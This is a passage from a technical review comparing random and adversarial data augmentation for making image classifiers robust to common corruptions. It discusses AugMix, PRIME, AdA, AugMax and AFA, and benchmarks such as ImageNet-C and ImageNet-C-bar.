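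Averaging may help for reasons unrelated to forgetting. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) had already reported that averaging parameters over the course of training improves generalisation. Averaging all the parameters, instead of only the 80% that changed most, still gave 77.8% on digits and 57.0% on PACS. These figures assume that the table's two column headings are swapped, as the other scores imply. So most of the gain does not depend on identifying which parameters have forgotten something. The main experiments apply averaging only to random augmentation, and it might improve worst-case training just as much.

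## Do hard or varied transformations help more against common corruptions?

On the standard corruption benchmarks, most of the improvement over ordinary training comes from varied random transformations, and searching for hard ones adds less. In one comparison on CIFAR-10-C, random transformations raised a network's accuracy by 15 percentage points, and searching for the hardest way to mix them added about one more. But searching over the strength of each operation, instead of over the mixture, gave lower accuracy than random choice.

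### Corruption benchmarks and mean corruption error

CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and Tiny ImageNet-C apply ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, each at five strengths, to smaller datasets. Researchers may not train on these corruptions but may use other image changes, so they have to decide how similar an augmentation may be to the test corruptions. Most leave out noise and blur, and some also leave out contrast and brightness changes.

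The usual score on ImageNet-C is mean corruption error (mCE), which *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early description of the benchmark, defines by comparison with AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is a network's error rate on corruption $c$ at strength $s$, its corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

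and mCE is the mean of the 15 corruption errors. Here is an invented example with two corruptions:

| Corruption | Network's errors at strengths 1 to 5 | AlexNet's errors | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70% | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100% | 250/400 = 62.5% |
| Brightness | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30% | 30, 35, 40, 45, 50% | 100/200 = 50% |

The mCE is 56.25%, although the network misclassifies only 35% of the images. Cutting every fog error rate by four points would lower the corruption error for fog by 5 points, while the same cut for brightness would lower the corruption error for brightness by 10. The mCE therefore gives more weight to corruptions that AlexNet handled well.

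On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, researchers don't divide by AlexNet's error rates, so mCE is simply the average error rate. On Tiny ImageNet-C, some divide by the error rates of a ResNet-18 with ordinary training instead. So mCE values are comparable only within one dataset and one convention. Corruption accuracy, the average accuracy over all corruptions and strengths, is easier to interpret.

### AugMix: random chains of operations

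Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, create each training image in three steps:

1. They apply three random chains of operations to the original image. Each chain has one to three operations, such as rotating, shearing or reducing the number of colour levels, at random strengths.
2. They average the three results pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to 1.
3. They blend this average with the original image in a random proportion.

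A long chain of operations can distort an image beyond recognition, but blending limits the distortion. To keep the test corruptions unseen, Hendrycks and colleagues removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout from their list of operations.

AugMix also penalises inconsistent predictions. It makes two random copies of each image and compares the network's label probabilities for the original, $p$, with those for the copies, $p'$ and $p''$:

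$$\text{loss} = L(\text{original}) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\left[\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \text{KL}(p'\,\|\,m) + \text{KL}(p''\,\|\,m)\right]$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the three sets of probabilities, and the term multiplied by $\lambda$ is their Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a network gives "cat" 90% on the original and 60% on both copies, with the rest going to "dog", the mean is 70% and the divergence is about 0.054. The divergence is at most $\ln 3$, about 1.1, whereas a single KL divergence has no upper limit. Only the loss on the original uses the correct label, so the transformed copies affect training only through the divergence term.

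Averaged over four network designs, AugMix reduced the error rate from 29.0% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 55.6% to 38.3% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C it reduced the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 68.4%, and the network also made fewer errors on clean images. Hendrycks and colleagues then tested the components separately on one network:

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
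| Ordinary | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| One random chain | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| One random chain with penalty | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed chains | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixed chains with penalty (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

Random chains alone achieved almost two thirds of the total improvement on CIFAR-10-C. They also did better than AutoAugment, which combines operations in ways tuned for accuracy and had an error rate of 23.9% on the same network. On ImageNet-C, however, tuned combinations did better than random ones, with an mCE of 72.7% against 76.1%.

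Mixing the chains lowered the error further, but not only because of variety. A mixture includes part of the original image, so it is also milder than the chains it contains. Adding further mixing with Mixup, which blends pictures of different objects, raised the error on CIFAR-10-C from 11.2% to 13.3%.

### PRIME: broader random families

Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), in *PRIME*, keep AugMix's way of chaining and mixing but replace its list of operations with three broad families of random transformations:

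- Filters add to each pixel a randomly weighted sum of the pixels around it, which can blur or sharpen an image or change its contrast.
- Warps shift pixels by smoothly varying distances, with no movement at the edges.
- Colour changes replace each colour value with another according to a random curve.

For each family, Modas and colleagues fix the average strength and the smoothness, then use the probability distribution with the highest entropy that meets these conditions. This spreads the draws as widely as the conditions allow. For filters, it means drawing every weight independently from a normal distribution. The colour curve for a value $x$ between 0 and 1 is

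$$x + \sum_{n} \beta_n \sin(\pi n x)$$

with random coefficients $\beta_n$. Black and white stay the same, because the sine is zero at both ends. On ImageNet $n$ goes up to 500, so the curve can oscillate rapidly, and two pixels of almost the same colour can end up visibly different. The result resembles noise, even though PRIME adds none.

PRIME had higher corruption accuracy than AugMix on all four datasets tested:

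| Benchmark | Ordinary | AugMix | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 74.0% | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 51.9% | 64.9% | 68.2% |
| ImageNet-C, 100 classes | 49.7% | 60.7% | 71.6% |
| ImageNet-C, all classes | 39.2% | 48.3% | 55.0% |

The comparison on all of ImageNet is less controlled than the others. The PRIME model started from a trained network, whereas the AugMix model was trained from scratch, and only AugMix used the consistency penalty.

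Modas and colleagues also trained on the families separately and in combination, using the 100-class version of ImageNet and no penalty. The best single family, filters, gave 64.1% corruption accuracy. The best pair, filters and colour, gave 67.5%, and all three gave 68.8%, so each added family helped less. Each family helped mostly with particular corruptions. Colour changes alone raised accuracy on noise from 27.3% to 67.4% but left accuracy on weather almost unchanged. Variety seems to help largely by making training more likely to include something similar to the test.

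The number of different transformed copies of each image mattered less. When Modas and colleagues generated four PRIME copies of each CIFAR-10 image in advance and trained only on those and the originals, corruption accuracy was 88.8%, compared with 89.3% when they generated new copies throughout training. On the 100-class ImageNet, accuracy was about 65% with one fixed copy, 67.2% with four and 68.8% with new copies. All these runs used the same number of parameter updates, so a few samples from broad families of transformations gave most of the benefit.

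They also multiplied the strength of all the transformations by a common factor, which changes difficulty without changing the families. As strength increased, corruption accuracy rose up to a point and then fell slightly, while clean accuracy fell throughout. The best factor for corruption accuracy was about 1 on the 100-class ImageNet but about 0.2 on CIFAR-10, so the default CIFAR-10 transformations were stronger than ideal.

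### AdA: adversarial changes to an image-to-image network

DeepAugment instead creates variety by passing each training image through a network that outputs another image, such as one built to sharpen or compress pictures. Random changes to the network's parameters distort the output in ways that are hard to write as formulas. People designed these changes by hand, 17 kinds for one network and 9 for the other, and DeepAugment applies them once, before training starts.

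Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, replace the random changes with a search. Their method, AdA, looks for the parameter change $\delta$ that maximises the classifier's loss:

$$\max_{\delta} L\left(f(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)),\, y\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its label, $f$ the classifier and $c_\phi$ the image-to-image network with its original parameters $\phi$. The change to each layer's parameters is limited to a small fraction of their overall size, about 1.5% in one setting. AdA searches for a separate change for each image by gradient ascent, with ten steps on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. If the resulting image differs too much from the original, AdA blends the two until they are similar enough.

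The table shows the error with and without AdA, for classifiers that also used other augmentations. AdA used one image-to-image network on CIFAR-10, EDSR, which increases image resolution, and four on ImageNet.

| Other augmentation | CIFAR-10-C error, without AdA | CIFAR-10-C error, with AdA | ImageNet-C mCE, without AdA | ImageNet-C mCE, with AdA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4% | 15.5% | 82.4% | 75.0% |
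| AugMix | 12.3% | 9.4% | 77.1% | 72.3% |
| DeepAugment | 11.9% | 12.4% | 73.0% | 65.5% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 8.0% | 7.8% | 70.1% | 62.9% |

On its own, AdA was worse than either random method on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-C it beat AugMix but not DeepAugment. Calian and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend combining the methods. On ImageNet-C, adding AdA to the two random methods combined lowered mCE by 7 points. On CIFAR-10-C the same combination had the lowest error reported at the time, but AdA contributed only 0.2 points, and adding it to DeepAugment alone slightly increased the error.

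The ImageNet classifiers were trained on images reduced to 128 by 128 pixels because the search takes a lot of computation. This probably explains why AugMix's mCE was 77.1% here and 68.4% in the original experiments. AdA's gains might differ at full resolution.

It is also unclear how much of the ImageNet gain comes from hardness. Two of AdA's four networks are not part of DeepAugment, so they also add new kinds of distortion. Using only EDSR, which DeepAugment already includes, AdA still lowered the combined methods' mCE from 70.1% to 64.3%. That is better evidence for the search, but AdA also makes new distortions throughout training, while DeepAugment's stay fixed. The main results do not include a control that applies random parameter changes of the same size at every step.

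The choice of network mattered more than the search, because the network determines which transformations the search can find. With a compression network instead of EDSR, AdA's error on CIFAR-10-C was 29.2%, about the same as with ordinary training, and clean accuracy fell from 91.2% to 75.2%. Calian and colleagues suspect that the compression network blurs CIFAR-10's small images too much.

The gains did not extend to ImageNet-V2, a test set of new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected, where no classifier trained with AdA beat the 63.0% accuracy of ordinary training. But on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, embroidery and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects, adding AdA to both random methods raised accuracy from 22.3% to 27.8%.

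### AugMax: random operations, adversarial mixing

AdA searches for the distortion itself, whereas *AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) keeps AugMix's random operations and searches only for the hardest way to mix them. Like AugMix, it draws three chains of operations, but it then uses gradient ascent to choose their weights and the proportion of the original image. If the network correctly classifies the images from two chains but not the third, the search shifts weight towards the third. The search is limited to distortions that the three chains contain, and it stops as soon as the network misclassifies the mixed image. AugMax is therefore a restricted, approximate form of per-example worst-case training.

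The paper's headline gains in corruption accuracy are the following:

| Benchmark | Network | AugMix | AugMax | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNeXt-29 | 89.08% | 92.11% | 3.03 |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNeXt-29 | 65.37% | 68.86% | 3.49 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | ResNet-18 | 36.85% | 38.67% | 1.82 |
| ImageNet-C, both with DeepAugment | ResNet-18 | 45.84% | 46.55% | 0.71 |

The first two gains are each the largest among three networks, and the average gains across all three are 1.9 and 2.8 points. On ImageNet-C without DeepAugment, the gain was 0.43 points. The Tiny ImageNet-C gain falls to 1.03 points when the three noise corruptions are excluded, which implies a gain of about 5 points on noise and 1 point on the other corruptions.

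These figures also reflect a change to the network. Most image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network using their mean and variance over a batch of images. Hard images have different statistics from clean ones, so AugMax uses separate batch normalisation for each. It also applies instance normalisation to half of the channels in each layer, rescaling each image by its own statistics. Wang, Xiao and colleagues report that AugMax improves only marginally on AugMix without these additional layers.

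To separate the two effects, they trained AugMix with the same layers, using a WideResNet and three training runs per method:

| Normalisation | CIFAR-10-C, AugMix | CIFAR-10-C, AugMax | CIFAR-100-C, AugMix | CIFAR-100-C, AugMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.01% | – | 64.56% | – |
| Separate for hard images | 89.11% | 89.60% | 64.07% | 65.06% |
| Separate, plus instance normalisation | 89.74% | 90.67% | 65.02% | 66.35% |

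On CIFAR-10-C, the full method gained 1.66 points over standard AugMix, with 0.73 from the layers alone and 0.93 from adversarial mixing. On CIFAR-100-C, adversarial mixing accounts for 1.33 of the 1.79 points gained. Without instance normalisation, the advantage of adversarial mixing on CIFAR-10-C was only 0.49 points, less than the spread between AugMax's runs. There is no such breakdown for the ResNeXt-29, which had the largest gains.

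Even AugMax's advantage of about one point may not come from hardness alone. AugMax's loss uses the correct label for both the original image and the hard copy, whereas AugMix's loss uses it only for the original. If each method kept its own loss in this comparison, part of AugMax's advantage could come from the extra labelled image.

### Hardness with the same operations

Wang, Xiao and colleagues also tried making other parts of the pipeline adversarial. AdvMix mixes the chains at random but uses worst-of-5 to choose the strengths of the operations, such as the angle of a rotation. AdvMax searches over both the strengths and the mixing weights, and adds an attack that bends the image. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

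| Training | What is adversarial | Clean | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 78.0% | 48.5% |
| AugMix | Nothing | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| AugMax | Mixing weights | 78.5% | 64.0% |
| AdvMix | Strengths | 72.4% | 56.9% |
| AdvMax | Strengths, mixing weights and bending | 56.6% | 38.7% |

AdvMix uses the same kinds of operation as AugMix, so comparing them comes close to testing the effect of harder transformations while holding variety fixed. Choosing harder strengths for these operations lowered both clean and corruption accuracy by about 6 points. AdvMax did worse than ordinary training, although its additional attack may be partly responsible.

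One possible reason that hard mixtures help while hard strengths hurt is that worst-of-5 tends to pick strengths near the end of each range, which would make the training images less recognisable and less varied. In the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, the search for the hardest contrast change similarly kept returning to one extreme. A mixture of random chains is less prone to this problem because each search starts from new operations.

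AugMax's stopping rule also favours moderate difficulty. Stopping the search at the first misclassification gave 90.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 90.4% when the search continued to the second and 90.2% when it continued to the third. These differences are small, but they don't suggest that a more thorough search would help.

The 1.3-point advantage of AugMax over AugMix in the table is also smaller than the effect of tuning. The same network reached 65.8% with AugMax in the main experiments, a difference of 1.7 points from the table, probably because those experiments used a smaller weight for the consistency penalty.

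### Random waves instead of a search

Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, tested whether a network can get the benefits of AugMax without its search. Their method, AFA, adds a striped pattern to each colour channel of an image. The pattern is a sine wave with a random frequency, direction and strength:

$$x_c + \sigma_c\, R\sin\left(2\pi f\,(u\cos\omega + v\sin\omega - \pi/4)\right)$$

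Here $x_c$ is the value of channel $c$ at position $(u, v)$, $f$ is the frequency, $\omega$ is the direction, $\sigma_c$ is the strength, and $R$ scales the wave to a standard size. Most strengths are low, but a few are high. Vaish and colleagues call the resulting images adversarial because they look unnatural and can fool a classifier. But AFA is average-case augmentation, because it doesn't search for the wave with the highest loss.

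AFA uses AugMax's separate treatment of hard images, including the separate normalisation layers. Each network trains on AugMix images through the main path and on either AugMax or AFA images through the other path. The table shows corruption accuracy for a ResNet-18.

| Benchmark | AugMix alone | With AugMax | With AFA, consistency penalty | With AFA, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 86.5% | 90.4% | 90.0% | 89.8% |
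| CIFAR-100-C | 61.6% | 65.8% | 66.0% | 66.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 36.3% | 38.7% | 38.5% | 38.7% |
| ImageNet-C | 31.5% | 36.5% | 36.8% | 41.1% |

With the same penalty, random waves and adversarial mixing were within half a point of each other on every benchmark. AFA's larger advantage on ImageNet-C appeared only after Vaish and colleagues replaced the penalty with an ordinary classification loss on the waved images, so the change of loss probably explains the larger advantage. They estimate that AugMax takes eight times, and AFA twice, the computation of ordinary training. Wang, Xiao and colleagues found that training with AugMax took only about twice as long as ordinary training, perhaps because its search usually stops early.

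This comparison does not isolate the effect of hardness, because sine waves are both random and a new family of transformation. It does show that gains of this size do not require a search. Results also vary between laboratories. With the same type of network, AugMix alone scored 86.5% on CIFAR-10-C here and 89.5% in the AugMax experiments. This 3-point gap is larger than AugMax's original gain of 0.9 points for this network.

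The separate path matters as much as the waves. On CIFAR-10-C, ordinary training gave 73.7% accuracy, adding waves to all the training images gave 83.3%, and sending the waved images through a separate path gave 88.2%. On ImageNet-C, the figures were 32.9%, 33.3% and 35.9%. The separate path also lets the network keep training on images without waves, which may help by itself.

Modas and colleagues cite AugMax and AdA but do not test PRIME against them, so the evidence on how PRIME compares with them is indirect. With a ResNet-18, PRIME improved on AugMix by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10-C and 3.3 on CIFAR-100-C, while AugMax improved on it by 0.9 and 3.1. Each gain is relative to the AugMix result in the same paper. On ImageNet-C, Vaish and colleagues report 43.6% accuracy for PRIME and 36.5% for AugMax. Some of this 7-point difference may come from the consistency penalty, which only the AugMax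 network used and which seems to have lowered accuracy in these experiments. Overall, broader families of random transformations have done at least as well as adversarial mixing, with less computation.

### Transformers and larger networks

Nearly all these results come from convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image. Transformers, the other main design, let distant parts of an image influence each other directly. Vaish and colleagues used ImageNet to train a compact convolutional transformer, which combines the two designs. The table compares its corruption accuracy with that of a ResNet-50.

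| Training | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with AFA | Transformer | Transformer with AFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 46.2% | 43.9% | 51.9% |
| PRIME | 49.2% | 53.9% | 54.1% | 58.7% |

Both random methods helped the transformer about as much as they helped the ResNet, and combining them worked best. The transformer does not use batch normalisation, so its gains cannot come from separate normalisation layers for the waved images. Adding AFA to PRIME's already broad set of transformations still improved the result by 4.6 points, which supports the case for variety. On CIFAR-100-C, however, a smaller transformer of the same type scored 67.9% with PRIME, with or without AFA.

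A larger network can matter more than the choice between random and adversarial augmentation. Calian and colleagues cite an mCE of 44.5% on ImageNet-C for a large ResNeXt-101 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment. A ResNet-50 trained with the same two methods has an mCE of 53.6%.

More training data may also change the comparison. Modas and colleagues cite evidence that transformers trained on large datasets are more robust to corruptions than standard convolutional networks, but leave open how much PRIME would add. The transformers that Vaish and colleagues tested were trained only on CIFAR or ImageNet, so their gains may not carry over to models pretrained on web-scale datasets, which already contain most of the ImageNet-C corruptions.

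## How closely must an unseen transformation resemble the training ones?

Augmentation helps most with unseen transformations that resemble those used in training. Training on one kind of noise or blur gives partial protection against other kinds, but little against unrelated transformations. It can also make a network worse at recognising foggy or low-contrast images. This holds for both random and worst-case training. Several methods that scored well on ImageNet-C lost most of their advantage on a benchmark of deliberately dissimilar corruptions.

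### Learning about blur without blurred images

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one type of simple operation, in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021). They overlaid randomly transformed copies of each picture, as AugMix does, and then tested the networks on motion blur, which none had seen in training. The networks trained on shifts, shears or rotations made far fewer errors than an ordinarily trained network, while those trained on colour changes did no better than the ordinary one.

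The likely reason is that overlaying several shifted copies of a picture makes it look blurred. Removing the test corruptions from the training operations is therefore not enough to make them truly unseen.

### A distance between transformations

To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues use the features of an ordinarily trained network. They apply a transformation $t$ to a fixed sample of images and average the resulting change in the features:

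$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\phi(t(x)) - \phi(x)\right]$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$. Two transformations are close if they change the features in similar ways, even if their formulas have nothing in common.

An augmentation method produces many different transformations, so comparing it with a corruption takes one more step. Mintun and colleagues draw a large sample $A$ of its transformations and keep the one nearest to the corruption's average position:

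$$\text{minimal sample distance} = \min_{a \in A}\left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c\left[f(c)\right]\right\rVert$$

Suppose there are only two features and the corruption lies at (3, 0). If an augmentation method produces transformations at (0, 1), (1, 0), (3, 1) and (−2, 4), its minimal sample distance is 1, the distance from (3, 1) to the corruption. The average of the four transformations is (0.5, 1.5), which is about 2.9 from the corruption. A broad method can therefore have a small minimal sample distance to many corruptions, even if its average is close to none of them.

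An experiment with mixtures supports comparing an unseen transformation with the nearest training transformation instead of the average one. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels into extreme values, and tested them on impulse noise. Error stayed low unless impulse noise made up almost none of the training mixture. A network apparently needs only occasional examples of a corruption to handle it, which favours random draws from a broad set. If rare examples are already enough, giving extra weight to the hardest transformations adds little. However, the training set contained the test corruption itself, not just a similar one.

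Mintun and colleagues formed all 512 possible subsets of nine common operations, five geometric and four affecting colour. For each CIFAR-10-C corruption, they compared each subset's distance from the corruption with the error of a network trained on that subset. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Brightness was one of the exceptions, perhaps because a single feature average represents it poorly.

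This correlation could partly reflect the number of operations in a subset, since larger subsets tend to come closer to every corruption. Individual operations have more specific effects. Adding solarisation, which inverts bright pixels, brought a subset closer to impulse noise but not to motion blur, while adding horizontal shifts brought it closer to motion blur but not to impulse noise.

### A benchmark of dissimilar corruptions

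If resemblance explains much of the success on ImageNet-C, augmentation methods should do worse on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C in feature space. The new benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, includes sparkles, checkerboards that hide parts of the image, and distortions like light through rippling water. The researchers set the strengths so that an ordinarily trained network had about the same error rate as on ImageNet-C (57.7% compared with 58.1%), and chose the corruptions before looking at any augmentation method's results.

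The table shows how many percentage points each method cut from the error rate of ordinary training. The last column leaves out one of the ten corruptions, blue noise, which scatters dark pixels over the image. Blue noise resembles impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may have missed this similarity.

| Method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-C-bar without blue noise |
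|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Adversarial noise training | 9.3 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 6.7 |

Every method lost some of its advantage on the new benchmark. Patch Gaussian, which adds random noise to square patches, matched AugMix on ImageNet-C but fell four points behind it there. Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints the training pictures in the styles of artworks, lost two thirds of its gain, even though its images look unlike any of the test corruptions. Resemblance as measured here therefore cannot explain every loss.

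Adversarial noise training is the only method in the table that searches for hard distortions, which it does by learning a noise distribution that the classifier handles badly. Nearly all of its gain on the new benchmark came from blue noise, so training on harder noise did not help much with other kinds of distortion. The comparison is imperfect because this network and the two that used DeepAugment came from earlier work with different training settings.

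Five other networks, whose robustness came mainly from their design or from extra training data, had error rates on the new corruptions between 3.4 points lower and 1.1 points higher than on ImageNet-C, so the new corruptions were not simply harder.

An improvement on ImageNet-C may come from overlap between the training transformations and the test corruptions. Mintun and colleagues compare augmentations to a training set and corruptions to a test set. ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions make a very small test set, so the researchers recommend developing a method on one set of corruptions and testing it on another, dissimilar set. They did not test PRIME, AdA or AugMax, so it is unknown how much of those methods' gains would remain on dissimilar corruptions. PRIME's noise-like colour changes are an obvious candidate for overlap.

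### Transfer within and between families

Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, in *Beyond Lp Norms* (2021), measured transfer among 24 transformations in five families. They trained a separate network on each transformation and tested it on all the others. Each training image received only one random setting of the transformation, so the results are for average-case augmentation, although the researchers describe the method as robust training against an adversary. They searched for the worst case only in testing, where they took the worst of 50 settings.

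They chose random settings because worst-of-10 training achieved similar accuracy on a ten-class subset of ImageNet but required six times as much computation. On rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images, however, worst-of-10 training had a clear advantage.

The table shows the average gain in worst-of-50 accuracy on ImageNet, in percentage points. The bold figures are for other members of the same family as the transformation used in training, which has its own column.

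| Family used in training | Same transformation | Geometric | Noise | Blur | Photometric | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 27.8 | **10** | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Noise | 37.3 | 0 | **6** | 3 | −4 | 0 |
| Blur | 26.7 | −1 | 3 | **8** | −6 | 0 |
| Photometric | 26.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **20** | 0 |
| Weather | 37.7 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −3 | **9** |

In four of the five families, other transformations in the same family as the training one received between a sixth and a little over a third of the direct gain. The photometric family did better, but it has only two members, brightness and a combined gamma and contrast change. Between families, the average effect was a loss of 0.25 points. Transfer was stronger on the ten-class subset, at 8 to 56 points within families and 2.3 on average between them, possibly because objects are harder to confuse when there are only ten classes.

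Sehwag and colleagues also trained one network on all 24 transformations, choosing one at random for each image. Average worst-of-50 accuracy rose from 21.4% to 50.0%, and each family gained nearly as much as it did when networks were trained on its members separately. The transformations therefore did not seem to compete for the network's capacity.

Clean accuracy also rose, from 68.4% to 71.8%, but the comparison network was trained without augmentation. The same type of network reached 76.0% in experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, who used standard random cropping. It is therefore unclear whether adding 24 transformations to a normal training recipe would raise or lower clean accuracy. There were also no unseen transformations left to test this network on, so its results don't show whether broad training helps with new ones.

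### From pixel changes to rotations

Pixel-level adversarial training is a stricter test of whether worst-case training gives general robustness, because small pixel changes look nothing like a rotation. Engstrom and colleagues tested networks trained this way on their grid of rotations and shifts.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | Random transformation | Worst rotation | Worst shift | Worst combination |
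|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 24.7% | 66.2% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel-level adversarial | 80.2% | 58.3% | 21.0% | 59.0% | 6.0% |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 71.0% | 89.8% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | Pixel-level adversarial | 98.7% | 88.0% | 72.0% | 34.1% | 1.2% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training on small pixel changes raised accuracy on the worst combination of rotation and shift by about three points, but lowered it on rotations alone and on shifts alone. Worst-of-10 training on rotations and shifts reached 69.2% on the worst combination. On MNIST, adversarial training greatly reduced accuracy, almost entirely because the model handled shifts worse. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that robustness to small pixel changes and robustness to rotations and shifts are largely independent.

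Sehwag and colleagues found that robustness also failed to transfer in the opposite direction. On the ten-class subset, a network trained on all their image transformations classified no images correctly under small worst-case pixel changes.

### From pixel changes to noise, blur and fog

Noise also changes pixels individually, so adversarial training has a better chance there. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain the connection with a simple geometric model. Suppose a flat boundary separates the images that a network classifies correctly from its errors, and a clean image lies at distance $d$ from it. Adding independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel moves the image towards or away from the boundary by a normally distributed amount, also with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a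 share $\mu$ of the noisy copies cross the boundary, then

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is only 0.23 away. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the noise moves it a total distance of about $0.1\sqrt{3072} = 5.5$, mostly parallel to the boundary. Pushing the boundary back slightly, as adversarial training does, can therefore prevent errors from random noise more than twenty times as large. Ford and colleagues found that real networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet roughly follow this formula.

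They then compared pixel-level adversarial training with training on random Gaussian noise, using CIFAR-10-C. The strength of the training noise was drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1. The test left out Gaussian noise but kept three other kinds of noise. The family averages below are calculated from their results for individual corruptions.

| Corruptions | Ordinary | Pixel-level adversarial | Random Gaussian noise |
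|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Noise (3) | 58.5% | 77.8% | 88.1% |
| Blur (5) | 74.6% | 81.8% | 76.5% |
| Weather and digital (7) | 85.1% | 81.7% | 81.5% |
| Fog, strongest | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% |
| Contrast, strongest | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |

Training with random noise scored higher overall than adversarial training, but only because of the noise corruptions. Without them, accuracy was 81.8% for adversarial training, 80.7% for ordinary training and 79.4% for random noise. Adversarial training was better than random noise on all five blurs. Both methods greatly reduced accuracy on strong fog and low contrast. The geometric model does not cover these corruptions, since fog does not move each image in a random direction.

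Even a barely visible difference between the training and test transformations can remove most of the benefit of augmentation. When Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise to ImageNet images in memory, training on noise raised accuracy on those images from 40.3% to 67.5%. On the published ImageNet-C files, where JPEG compression had slightly altered the same kind of noise, it raised accuracy only from 36.6% to 40.3%.

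### Why tuning changed the result

Other researchers had reported that pixel-level adversarial training did not help with common corruptions. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) argue that these studies used existing networks trained on pixel changes that were too large. The usual limit lets each colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. With that limit, their network reached 73.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, slightly below the 74.5% from ordinary training, but with a limit of one step it reached 82.7%. Limiting the total change to the image rather than the change to each colour value gave 83.4%. Larger limits lower accuracy on clean images, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it.

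The size of the changes does not explain everything, because Ford and colleagues' network also used the limit of 8 and still improved on ordinary training by 4.6 points. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to network design and training settings.

They also found that the results of noise training depend on how many of the images have noise added. A network trained with noise on every image reached 80.5%, while one trained with noise on half the images reached 85.0%. The first network had overfitted to the strength of the noise. After training at $\sigma = 0.05$, its loss was lowest at almost exactly that strength and rose with stronger or weaker noise.

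A network trained with Gaussian noise of a fixed strength can overfit to that strength because noise in thousands of dimensions nearly always has about the same total size. The network therefore trains on the surface of a sphere around each image, which leaves the inside unconstrained. Adversarial training covers every change up to its limit, including small ones, and did not show this overfitting. Mixing in clean images fixes much of the problem for random noise. Drawing the noise strength from a range, as Ford and colleagues did, should also help.

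Tuned adversarial training was therefore competitive with simple noise but not with broader augmentation. The table shows results for the same type of network on CIFAR-10-C and a 100-class version of ImageNet-C.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 47.5% |
| Pixel-level adversarial, best setting | 83.4% | 48.4% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 85.0% | 55.2% |
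| AugMix without consistency penalty | 86.6% | 52.3% |
| AugMix with penalty | 88.6% | 59.3% |
| AugMix with penalty and feature-level adversarial training | 89.6% | 61.1% |

Training with Gaussian noise has an unfair advantage because the benchmarks contain noise. On the larger images, adversarial training alone added less than a point. The method in the last row makes worst-case changes to both the image's pixels and the network's internal features. It improved on AugMix by one to two points, so adding hard examples to varied ones can help.

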